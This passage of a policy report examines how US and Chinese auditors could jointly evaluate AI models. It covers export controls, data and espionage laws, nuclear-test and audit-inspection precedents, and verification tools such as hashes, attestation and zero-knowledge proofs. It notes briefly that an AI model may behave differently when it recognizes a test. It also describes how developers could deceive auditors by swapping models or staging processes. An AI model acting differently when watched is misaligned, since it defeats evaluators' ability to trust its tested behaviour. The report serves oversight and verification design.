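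Developers may also agree to restrictions that no law requires. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity involving its models, and has promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. If a Chinese evaluator reported a serious jailbreak to Anthropic, American officials would probably hear about it.

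### Model weights and borrowed computing power

In January 2025, the Biden administration also added a control on model weights to the regulations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule covered only the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that BIS believed no model had yet reached. It exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest model with published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

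A new BIS rule formally removed that control on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. An auditor therefore no longer has to ask whether a model passed a fixed training threshold. Secret weights are presumably still software or technology under the general export regulations, so the Entity List and the restrictions on military intelligence would apply, and BIS could write to a developer as it wrote to Anthropic.

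The November rule mainly concerns computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting round chip controls by using data centres in third countries. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there.

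Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A joint test of one open-weight model would normally need far fewer. But the total covers a whole data centre or several linked ones, so even a small test could push a provider over the threshold if it already had many Chinese customers.

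The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries, but exempts many buyers headquartered in the United States. A new testing centre set up in Singapore as neutral ground, and owned jointly by American and Chinese organizations, might need a licence to buy its hardware. Renting a small amount of existing computing capacity would probably be easier.

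### The American rule on bulk personal data

A separate Justice Department rule limits the transfer of Americans' personal data to China and five other countries. It took effect in April 2025, and further duties, such as audits and record-keeping, followed that October. The rule covers bulk data, including health or financial data on more than 10,000 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, and ordinary personal identifiers for more than 100,000 people. Removing names doesn't exempt the data. Data about US government staff or sensitive government sites can be covered in any quantity.

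The rule bans most sales and similar commercial transfers of such data to Chinese organizations. It allows some employment and vendor contracts if the American side follows CISA's security requirements. An American developer could therefore break the law by licensing a large set of user conversations to a Chinese evaluator. If it hired the evaluator to analyze them instead, it would need to meet those requirements. Most test prompts contain no real person's data, so the rule would rarely affect a shared benchmark.

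### Chinese data laws

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, protects data according to its importance to the state. A company needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. The broad definition covers data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if someone leaked or misused it. Since March 2024, companies have not had to treat data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told them to or have published a notice that covers it. A regulator can still issue a new notice after a project has begun.

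Article 36 of the law forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The fine can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases. METR is not a judicial or law enforcement body, but it is unclear whether the ban applies if METR plans to share the data with CAISI, which belongs to the same department as the bureau that enforces export controls. The law doesn't define a law enforcement body or explain how the ban applies to an intermediary. Similar Chinese restrictions complicated a long dispute over American inspections of financial audits.

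This uncertainty affects the proposal that auditors act as trusted intermediaries and report to both governments. An auditor could reduce the risk by leaving the records in China and giving the US government only a conclusion, but US officials would then have less evidence for it.

The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 sets separate rules for personal data. The amounts in the table come from provisions the Cyberspace Administration issued in March 2024 and include everyone whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules.

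| Data leaving China | Usual requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Data from academic cooperation or trade that contain no personal or important data | No special export procedure |
| Non-sensitive personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | No special export procedure |
| Non-sensitive data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | Official standard contract or certification |
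| Non-sensitive data on more than 1 million people, sensitive data on 10,000 or more, or any important data | Government security assessment |

Sensitive data include medical details, financial accounts, religious beliefs and information about children under 14, all of which people discuss with chatbots. China also counts giving someone abroad access to data on a Chinese server as an export, so the rules still apply if an auditor in California views the logs remotely.

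### Secrets, espionage and foreign non-profits

The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, covers secrets in science, technology and economic development as well as defence. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they became public. Outsiders often can't tell which documents fall into either group. If Shanghai AI Lab tested a model for a ministry, a foreign partner might not know whether the test's existence was secret.

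The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in July 2023, is harder still to apply. It extends the definition of espionage to include obtaining documents, data or materials "related to national security and interests", even if nobody has marked them as secret, and it doesn't define those interests. An auditor's normal questions could fall within that wording. To assess a developer's security, the auditor needs to know how the company protects its weights, where its computers are and which government bodies use its models.

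Foreign companies that investigate Chinese businesses have already had trouble. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that checks companies' backgrounds, and detained five of its Chinese employees. They later fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval. An AI audit invited by the developer would be less provocative than Mintz's work. Even so, a careful auditor would probably avoid some useful questions, and Chinese staff, who would face the greatest personal risk, might refuse to answer others.

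American restrictions can be just as hard to predict as Chinese ones. Chinese statutes are broad and give officials wide discretion. American regulations are much more detailed, but the June letter to Anthropic gave no specific reason and took effect immediately. American companies can challenge such a letter in an independent court, as Anthropic's customer did, while a foreign auditor in China is less likely to overturn a national security decision.

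Non-profits must also comply with a law, in force since January 2017, on foreign non-governmental organizations that work in mainland China. Such an organization must either register an office with the police, with an approved government body as its sponsor, or file for temporary activity through a Chinese partner. The partner must be a state body, public institution or certain kind of social organization, so a Chinese evaluator set up as a company would not qualify. Article 53 of the law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese research institutions to other rules, but it is unclear whether METR would count as a research institution. METR could avoid the question by working remotely on published models or by meeting its partner in a third country.

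### Chinese controls on technology and software flaws

China's Commerce Ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, it added several AI technologies, including some for understanding speech and for marking exam papers automatically. Technical services can also count as exports. A short script for counting refusals is unlikely to need a licence, but a Chinese laboratory should check before it sends a foreign partner an advanced speech or grading system. It should use the current lists, because China introduced new export controls on AI in 2026.

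Hacking tests raise a more specific problem because rules that took effect in September 2021 restrict who can be told about software flaws. Software makers must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and anyone who finds an undisclosed flaw may not give it to any foreign organization other than the product's maker. If a joint test in Beijing found a new flaw in Chrome, the Chinese team could tell Google but not METR. The partners can mostly avoid this problem by using flaws that are already public or software they wrote for the test.

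### Limits that companies set by contract

A test that both governments allow may still break a developer's terms of service. OpenAI doesn't support use of its services from mainland China, and began blocking more of that traffic in July 2024. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have also excluded organizations that are more than 50 percent owned by companies from unsupported regions, including China, wherever they operate. A Chinese-owned evaluator with an office in London could therefore be ineligible. American developers also commonly forbid customers from using a model's answers to build competing models.

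These are private contracts, so a developer can make an exception. A Chinese evaluator that wanted to test Claude openly would need written permission, which should also specify which results the evaluator could publish. Developers of open-weight models have usually given this permission in advance through their licences.

Auditors must also keep developers' information confidential. METR's right to publish its findings about Anthropic doesn't let it show Concordia AI its working notes. OpenAI would have even more reason to keep source code and training data from a third party. A joint project therefore needs the developer's consent from the start, with terms that specify who may see each kind of record. If METR collected the evidence first and asked later, it might be able to share only what it had already published.

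### Four cases

The results below assume that no new order or listing has intervened.

| Case | United States | China | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a benchmark together | Open | Open if it contains no protected data or undisclosed flaws | Open |
| Sending unpublished test code to a Chinese laboratory | Review; licence for listed laboratories and some hacking tools | Usually open | Legal review, sometimes a licence |
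| A Chinese national testing a closed model in a US office | Open for ordinary queries; review for deeper access | Few direct limits | Open or legal review, with the developer's consent |
| Receiving user logs from a Chinese developer | Few limits on receiving them | Review, and often a formal procedure | Legal review; barred in some cases |

Suppose METR and Shanghai AI Lab write 400 questions about online fraud and agree to publish them all. The American team can send its drafts to its Chinese co-authors because it intends to publish them. It could even send them to BAAI, since the Entity List covers only items subject to the regulations. The Chinese team would need to leave out real customers' data and undisclosed software flaws. If the partners decided to withhold 100 questions so that developers couldn't train models on them, the exclusion for published information would no longer cover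 those questions, and sending them would require the same checks as sending unpublished code.

For unpublished code, the recipient matters as much as the contents. An American evaluator could probably send Concordia AI a simple program that runs prompts and records refusals, after confirming that the program was EAR99 and that no military or listed user would receive it. The evaluator would need a licence to send the same program to BAAI or Z.ai, and would probably not get one. If the program created attacks on real software, the evaluator might need a licence regardless of the recipient. Publishing the program would avoid most of these restrictions, but developers could then train their models to pass the test.

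The third case depends less on the tester's passport than on what she sees and whom she works for. A Chinese citizen on METR's staff in California needs no licence now to send prompts to Fable 5 and read the answers, though this would have been barred between 12 and 30 June. If the developer also showed her source code, weights or details of its computers, its lawyers would have to classify each item, and information about how to build advanced chips or servers might well need a licence. If she were visiting from Shanghai AI Lab, the developer's terms may also exclude her employer. A visitor from BAAI would be harder to admit, because showing her controlled material could count as giving it to a listed organization. Employers should also be careful about excluding everyone of Chinese origin, since American law forbids discrimination by national origin and treats permanent residents like US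 citizens under the deemed export rules.

Finally, suppose DeepSeek agrees to send an American auditor the conversations of 5,000 users, to show how often people try to misuse its model. The number is small, but some users will have mentioned an illness or a bank account, so DeepSeek would probably need a standard contract or certification. It would also need a lawful reason to share the conversations, which may mean asking each user for separate consent. If 20,000 users had mentioned such details, it would need a government security assessment. Sending the conversations to an American law enforcement agency without Chinese approval would be illegal for any number of users. DeepSeek might also fear that an American court could order the auditor to hand over the conversations once they had left China.

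DeepSeek could remove names from its logs, but conversations often contain enough detail to identify the speaker. Chinese law exempts only data that nobody can trace back to a person. An American auditor could more simply send a program to a Chinese evaluator, who would run it on DeepSeek's computers and return only totals, such as 40 attempted frauds in 10,000 conversations. The auditor would have to trust that the evaluator had run the right program on the complete logs.

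## Whether findings can be trusted across the border

A company can mislead an honest auditor in several ways. It can supply a substitute model, such as a version that refuses more requests than the one it sells. It can hand over genuine records but leave out the week when a safety test failed. It can also stage a process, for instance by setting up a safety committee that meets only when visitors come.

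Even if the auditor avoids these problems, people in the other country still have to believe the report. Suppose Concordia AI examined DeepSeek's unreleased models and found nothing alarming. Officials in Washington would ask whether DeepSeek had fooled Concordia and whether the Chinese government had edited the report. Officials in Beijing could ask the same about METR's work at Anthropic.

Rival countries have faced similar problems of trust before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and since 2022 American inspectors have read the files of accountants who audit Chinese companies.

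### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974, prohibited underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the limit had little to do with what instruments could measure. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but his defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Both countries later said they were observing the treaty, though neither ratified it for well over a decade.

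American analysts estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. They measured a wave's magnitude M and worked out the yield q, in kilotons, from the formula M = A + B log q + a correction for local geology. The constants A and B came from explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada. The hot rock beneath the Nevada site absorbs more of a seismic wave than the rock beneath the Soviet sites does, so a Soviet bomb looked larger than an American bomb of the same size. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons.

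The US government adopted only about half the correction for geology that the data suggested, and from 1981 it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the accusations on this neglect.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. The method works only if the host country lets foreigners set up equipment beside its weapon.

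Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The two sides agreed to settle the argument by comparing their methods on the same explosions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). Technicians from both countries began working together at the Nevada site in April 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*). They measured an American test there on 17 August (Reagan Library, 1988) and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

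In Nevada, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have broken the treaty, while Soviet seismic stations gave 140. American officials said the test was within the limit. They were probably right, because the government claimed only that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so even the higher reading was consistent with a true yield of about 125 kilotons. For the Soviet explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* gives 113 kilotons from seismic waves. This was very close to the on-site measurements, so the seismic method, which Washington had dismissed, worked about as well as CORRTEX, which it preferred.

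The two governments completed new verification rules, and in September 1990 the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously. Van der Vink and Paine still regard the emphasis on CORRTEX as a delaying tactic. The method requires technicians to prepare the site in advance, so it can't detect a secret test or help police a complete ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that opposed nuclear testing, but a former Pentagon official said much the same about his own colleagues' motives. The US government also refused to publish the yield of the Soviet test, apparently against Soviet wishes. Joint measurement can therefore settle a technical dispute between two governments while leaving everyone else unable to check the result.

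### What the nuclear case offers evaluators

The experiment's most useful lesson for AI evaluators is that an instrument calibrated at home can give wrong readings abroad. One government made serious accusations for years because of this error. Differences in test set-up could lead an American evaluator to make the same mistake about a Chinese model, or a Chinese evaluator about an American one. Both sides could test one open-weight model with their own methods and explain any difference in their results before relying on each other's reports about closed models.

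Combining methods also helps, if their errors are independent. Suppose one seismic method is accurate to within a factor of 2, meaning that 95 percent of its readings of a 150-kiloton test fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. With Z independent methods, each accurate to within a factor K, the combined factor is e^(ln K ÷ √Z). Two methods reduce a factor of 2 to about 1.6, and three to 1.5. Two AI laboratories that use the same software and prompts would gain less from combining their results, because they may make the same errors.

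Imperfect measurement can still deter cheating, because a country can't know in advance which way the error will go. A 300-kiloton Soviet test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and about the same chance of measuring over 600. American officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, as if the Soviets could use the whole margin of error to cheat. The treaty's terms excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, and an agreement based on AI test scores would need a similar allowance.

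The comparison with AI fails in important ways. Instruments abroad can detect a large explosion whether or not its owner wants them to, but they can't detect a developer replacing one model with another, which takes seconds. The nuclear scientists were measuring a single physical quantity against a limit both governments had signed, whereas evaluators have no agreed unit for dangerous abilities and no agreed limit. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, while a bomb is unaffected by a measuring cable lowered next to it.

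### American inspections of Chinese audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years it couldn't fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between US PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* explains that, without official approval, Chinese rules generally barred foreign securities regulators from carrying out inspections in China and barred anyone from giving them documents.

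Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If China obstructed inspections for three years in a row, the act would ban US trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. In 2021, the PCAOB formally found that China was obstructing inspections. It reached an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry in August 2022, and that December Congress shortened the three-year period to two.

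PCAOB (2022) lists three conditions for complete access. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors could see the full working papers and keep what they needed. They could also interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

The board tested the agreement at once by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The staff deliberately chose the kinds of audits China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. They began with five audits and added three as they learned more, one because of a firm's disclosure on the first day. Chinese officials handed over two large batches of documents on time and arranged for the witnesses to appear. In December 2022, the board withdrew its finding of obstruction.

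The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems*. In these seven cases, they believed the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its work, which doesn't mean the clients' accounts were false. The board had said its preliminary findings were similar to those from first inspections in other countries, so they don't show that Chinese auditors were unusually bad. In November 2023, the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

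The arrangement still works, though both sides have to maintain it. In October 2026, Demetrios Logothetis became the first head of the board to visit mainland China. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The American side said it would not lower its standards in China, and Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes continued full access as the key to cooperation.

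In February, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, told senators that Chinese auditors would be one of its main concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). But Canadian Accountant cites a Financial Times report that the board will substantially reduce its inspection staff.

### Why the inspectors' right to choose matters

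An AI audit would need the same right to choose records. In a hypothetical example, a developer has records of 100 safety tests and has falsified ten of them. If the auditor picks eight at random, the chance of including at least one false record is about 58 percent. If the auditor picks 30, it rises to about 98 percent. If the developer picks the records, the chance can be zero even if the auditor reads 90 of them. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detecting the falsification, because the auditor may not recognize a false record.

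Records of AI work are harder to check against outside evidence than financial records are. An accountant can compare a company's books with statements from its bank. An AI auditor can compare training logs with electricity bills and chip purchases, but that comparison won't show whether someone deleted the transcript of a failed test.

The American threat would also be hard to reproduce. Chinese companies accepted inspections partly because they wanted American investors, but DeepSeek can publish a model without access to American stock exchanges. Washington might offer chips in exchange for inspections, but that would bring the dispute over export controls into every audit. China has some leverage because it could restrict American companies' business there, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China.

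The accounting case also needed no neutral party. American inspectors convinced an American board, and China needed only to believe that they would handle the files properly. A finding about an AI company has to convince two sceptical governments if both are to act on it.

### Technical and practical safeguards

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says some claims are already checkable or soon will be. These include claims about how much computing power a company has, how it divides that power between training and use, and whether it followed a testing procedure. Methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to prove anything to another party.

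Six safeguards could make a foreign report more believable. The ratings in the last column are judgments about the strongest current models.

| Safeguard | What it proves | What it leaves open | Ready at frontier scale? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fingerprint, or hash | Two files are identical | Whether customers receive that model | Yes |
| Neutral host | Neither rival controlled the test machines | Whether the developer delivered the right model | For open-weight models |
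| Mixed team | Both sides saw the same test | Whatever the company hid from both | Technically; law and consent may prevent it |
| On-site clean room | What the records shown to auditors contain | Missing or invented records | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Hardware attestation | A certain chip ran certain software | Physical tampering; work on other chips | In part |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular hidden model produced an answer | Whether the company uses that model elsewhere | No |

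#### Fingerprints

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the file changes the string completely, and with the standard functions, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string. Hashing even a very large model takes very little computation compared with running a serious evaluation.

For open-weight models, evaluators can use hashes today without anyone's help. If CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had each published the hash of their copy of GLM-5.2, readers could have ruled out different files as the reason the two evaluators' scores differed slightly.

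For a closed model, the developer could publish a hash of the weights before the audit, and the auditor would confirm that the weights on the test machine matched it. A later auditor could then check whether the servers that answer customers held the same file. Customers can't check this through an ordinary account, so the hash catches a substitution only if someone inspects the servers. Companies also change their models often, and even compressing the weights changes the hash, so the developer would need to keep a list of versions. The list would also need to cover the developer's filters and standing instructions, which affect behavior but aren't part of the weights.

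Hashes also make it harder to change old logs undetected. Each day's log can include the previous day's hash, and the company can send the latest hash to an outsider every evening. If it later deleted the week of the failed test, the hashes would no longer match. But the company could still have logged something false in the first place.

#### Neutral hosts and mixed teams

A neutral host is either a third party that runs the agreed test on its own computers or a data centre that the rivals build and guard together. Neither side can then alter the results alone. A hash can confirm that the model on the host is the one the developer named.

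Any competent institute could do this for an open-weight model. Moving a closed model to a third country is much riskier, because it creates another copy of the weights that someone could steal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests jointly built data centres for sensitive work, but doesn't identify one that already hosts such work on frontier AI.

A mixed team reduces suspicion without moving the model across the border. An American and a Chinese evaluator sit at the same screen, save the same transcript and sign a record of what each saw. If they disagree about whether a model finished a hacking task, they can write down the disagreement while the evidence is in front of them, which is better than arguing about it months later in separate reports.

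Such a team could borrow rules from the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country may inspect the aircraft first, to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply an aircraft of its own. In an AI audit, the developer could likewise inspect the visitors' test software before they ran it. But the developer shouldn't see the test questions in advance, because it could then train the model to pass.

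#### On-site clean rooms

Auditors who need secret records can read them in a controlled room at the company. They leave their phones outside, use the company's computers and take out only notes that both sides have checked. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarize information that is too sensitive to share directly, but someone would have to verify the summary.

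On-site inspection is feasible now, and METR's work on Anthropic's premises is similar. It convinces the auditors who are present more than the people abroad who read their report. The PCAOB insisted that its inspectors be allowed to keep documents as well as view them. If AI auditors can take away only a conclusion, a sceptical government has much less to examine. The company could keep a sealed copy of everything the auditors saw and publish its hash, so that a second team could return to examine the same material if someone disputed the report.

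#### Hardware attestation

Some recent chips can report what software they are running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with the key. An evaluator elsewhere checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. A related technique, confidential computing, also keeps data encrypted while the chip processes it, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it.

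Using chips with these features, METR could test a Chinese developer's model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions. Both sides would inspect the test program, then the developer would supply the model and METR would supply the questions. Each would learn only the final score. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that such chips already make some verification possible, but warns that some governments could probably break the secrecy.

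That warning is serious because the company under audit often owns the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted the keys that recent Intel processors use for attestation. On AMD processors, they recovered other secret keys from software that the chip was supposed to protect. An auditor can have the machine guarded or bring a trusted one, but much of the assurance then comes from physical security rather than from the chip.

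The two countries would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Americans might be just as suspicious of a certificate from Huawei.

Simpler devices could help check claims about computing power. The UN brief describes power meters that detect tampering and monitors that record how much data passes between chips. These might reveal a large training run that a company hadn't declared. They wouldn't show what the chips were calculating, and the company could avoid them by renting other chips abroad. The most optimistic estimate for more ambitious hardware is two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it's impossible.

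#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer first publishes a hash or similar commitment to its secret weights. The evaluator then sends a prompt, and the developer returns the model's answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's chips.

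Proving a run still takes far too long for the largest models. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 300 prompts could take 75 hours, and frontier models are much larger. A hacking agent may also call its model hundreds of times during one task.

A proof that an answer came from the committed model would rule out a substitute during the test, but the developer could still have committed to its safest model and kept a more dangerous one for its own staff. Until the proof technique improves, an auditor could save a sample of answers, rerun the same prompts on the committed model in a clean room, and compare the results. Small differences between chips can change an answer, so the auditor would have to allow for some mismatches.

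None of these safeguards would expose a committee that meets only when visitors come. To detect one, auditors need to choose whom they interview, compare the committee's minutes with the company's decisions, and hear from employees who can report problems without losing their jobs. The UN brief lists whistleblower protection as one way to verify claims. A Chinese employee who spoke to a foreign auditor might need more protection than the auditor could offer.

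### Third-country hosts

Singapore is an obvious candidate to host. Its institute has led tests for the international network, and it has worked on red-teaming with China's BAAI. It therefore has experience with Western governments and at least one Chinese developer of advanced models, and it has staff who can work in English and Mandarin.

A new centre in Singapore would still be subject to the two rivals' laws, which could restrict the transfer of secret weights and the purchase of chips. Singapore also has its own interests, including trade and security ties that either rival could threaten. Both rivals would want to know what Singapore's government could demand from the centre.

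The accounting inspections suggest that a site can be useful without being neutral. In 2022, the inspectors worked in Hong Kong, which is part of China but has a separate legal system. By October 2026, they were working in Shanghai. Starting with a limited exercise in Hong Kong, an acceptable site, may have made later work on the mainland easier, although the threat of a trading ban remained throughout.

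Singapore could begin as a referee that holds no secret weights. Suppose METR and Shanghai AI Lab test the same open-weight model. Each sends the referee a single hash of its results and a random code, which keeps anyone from guessing the scores from the hash. After both hashes arrive, the teams reveal their results and codes. Neither can adjust its score to match or embarrass the other, and outsiders can check that the published results are the original ones. The referee could also draw the test questions at random from a pool that both sides wrote.

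This arrangement would cost little and work with current technology. It would protect the independence that makes a second result valuable, though it wouldn't prove that both teams had tested carefully. Britain could do the same technical work, but Beijing would find it less persuasive because Britain is a close American ally.

### Whether private auditors can be neutral

Auditors can act as trusted intermediaries only if both governments believe them, even though they work for neither. Private status alone gives the governments little reason to do so, because either one can use its laws to obtain an auditor's records or cut off its access. Employees with families in either country may also feel pressure that isn't written into any contract.

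The best precedent for private intermediaries is encouraging because private scientists got access that their own government had declined to seek, though it doesn't show that such intermediaries are neutral. In May 1986, the NRDC agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, two years before the official experiment. The following year, the White House rejected a plan to expand such work under a US government agency. American universities later negotiated a larger network with the Soviet academy.

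A sceptic could fairly have called the project political, because the NRDC campaigned against nuclear testing and the Soviet government wanted a test ban at the time. But anyone with the seismic records could analyze them, and the records didn't depend on the scientists' opinions. An AI auditor can get some of the same benefit by publishing its prompts, code and transcripts wherever this is safe. When it works inside a company, it can publish much less, so readers have to rely more on its character.

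The accounting case shows the risk of relying on an auditor's character. KPMG and PwC are famous private firms, yet American inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they inspected. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to inspect AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A government would approve its standards. If that government were American, Beijing would have little reason to accept the body as neutral, and Washington would object to one that answered to Beijing.

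Readers may trust a joint finding from two auditors whose loyalties are in doubt more than a finding from one auditor that claims to be neutral. METR and Concordia AI could examine the same evidence, then publish a joint statement where they agree and separate statements where they don't. A false agreement would require both governments to press the auditors toward the same conclusion, which could happen if both wanted to hide a danger. The auditors could also set the date and headings of their report in advance. If a section were then left empty, readers would know that someone had withheld a finding, even if the auditors weren't free to explain why.

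## Whether politics will let the work last

Even if both governments believed the auditors, they would have to keep permitting the work. Official US–China talks on AI began only in May 2024, stopped when the American presidency changed hands, and restarted in 2026 alongside trade negotiations. Researchers from the two countries kept meeting while the official talks were stopped, and some observers conclude that technical cooperation can survive political trouble.

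### The official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

At the first meeting, in Geneva, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report based on Chinese state radio, says that the two sides discussed technological risks and global governance, and that China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. Singer describes American technical experts facing Chinese diplomats, while Asia Society considers both delegations short of technical expertise. Neither delegation was led by an organization that tests models.

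In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Geneva channel ended with Biden's presidency. Asia Society mainly blames the channel's reliance on generalists, but a change of policy could explain the ending just as well, and the new administration might have dropped a channel staffed by engineers too. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li published by China Focus, recounts that Trump revoked Biden's main AI order within hours of taking office and that the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025.

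Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue", while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but a month later Washington had not issued a matching statement.

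The talks became more specific in September. After meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said Washington had proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026)). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations. Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

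The two governments described the agreement in similar terms but not with the same enthusiasm. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China said it respected the American wording. Trump also told reporters that he did not want to share American technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His position leaves room for exchanging general methods, but it is a bad sign for anyone hoping to show Chinese evaluators an unreleased American model.

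Bessent made the official statement most relevant to auditors in a 10 November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He described this as an expectation rather than an agreement, and did not say who would do the exchanging. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

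Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His call was more general than Bessent's remark about testing. The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The White House had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

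Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement could go well beyond the Lima statement, but its scope is unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring once to "any military decisions" and once only to a "major military operation". Only the first would clearly cover software that sorts surveillance images. Outside evaluators could not verify compliance with either version without access that armed forces are very unlikely to give.

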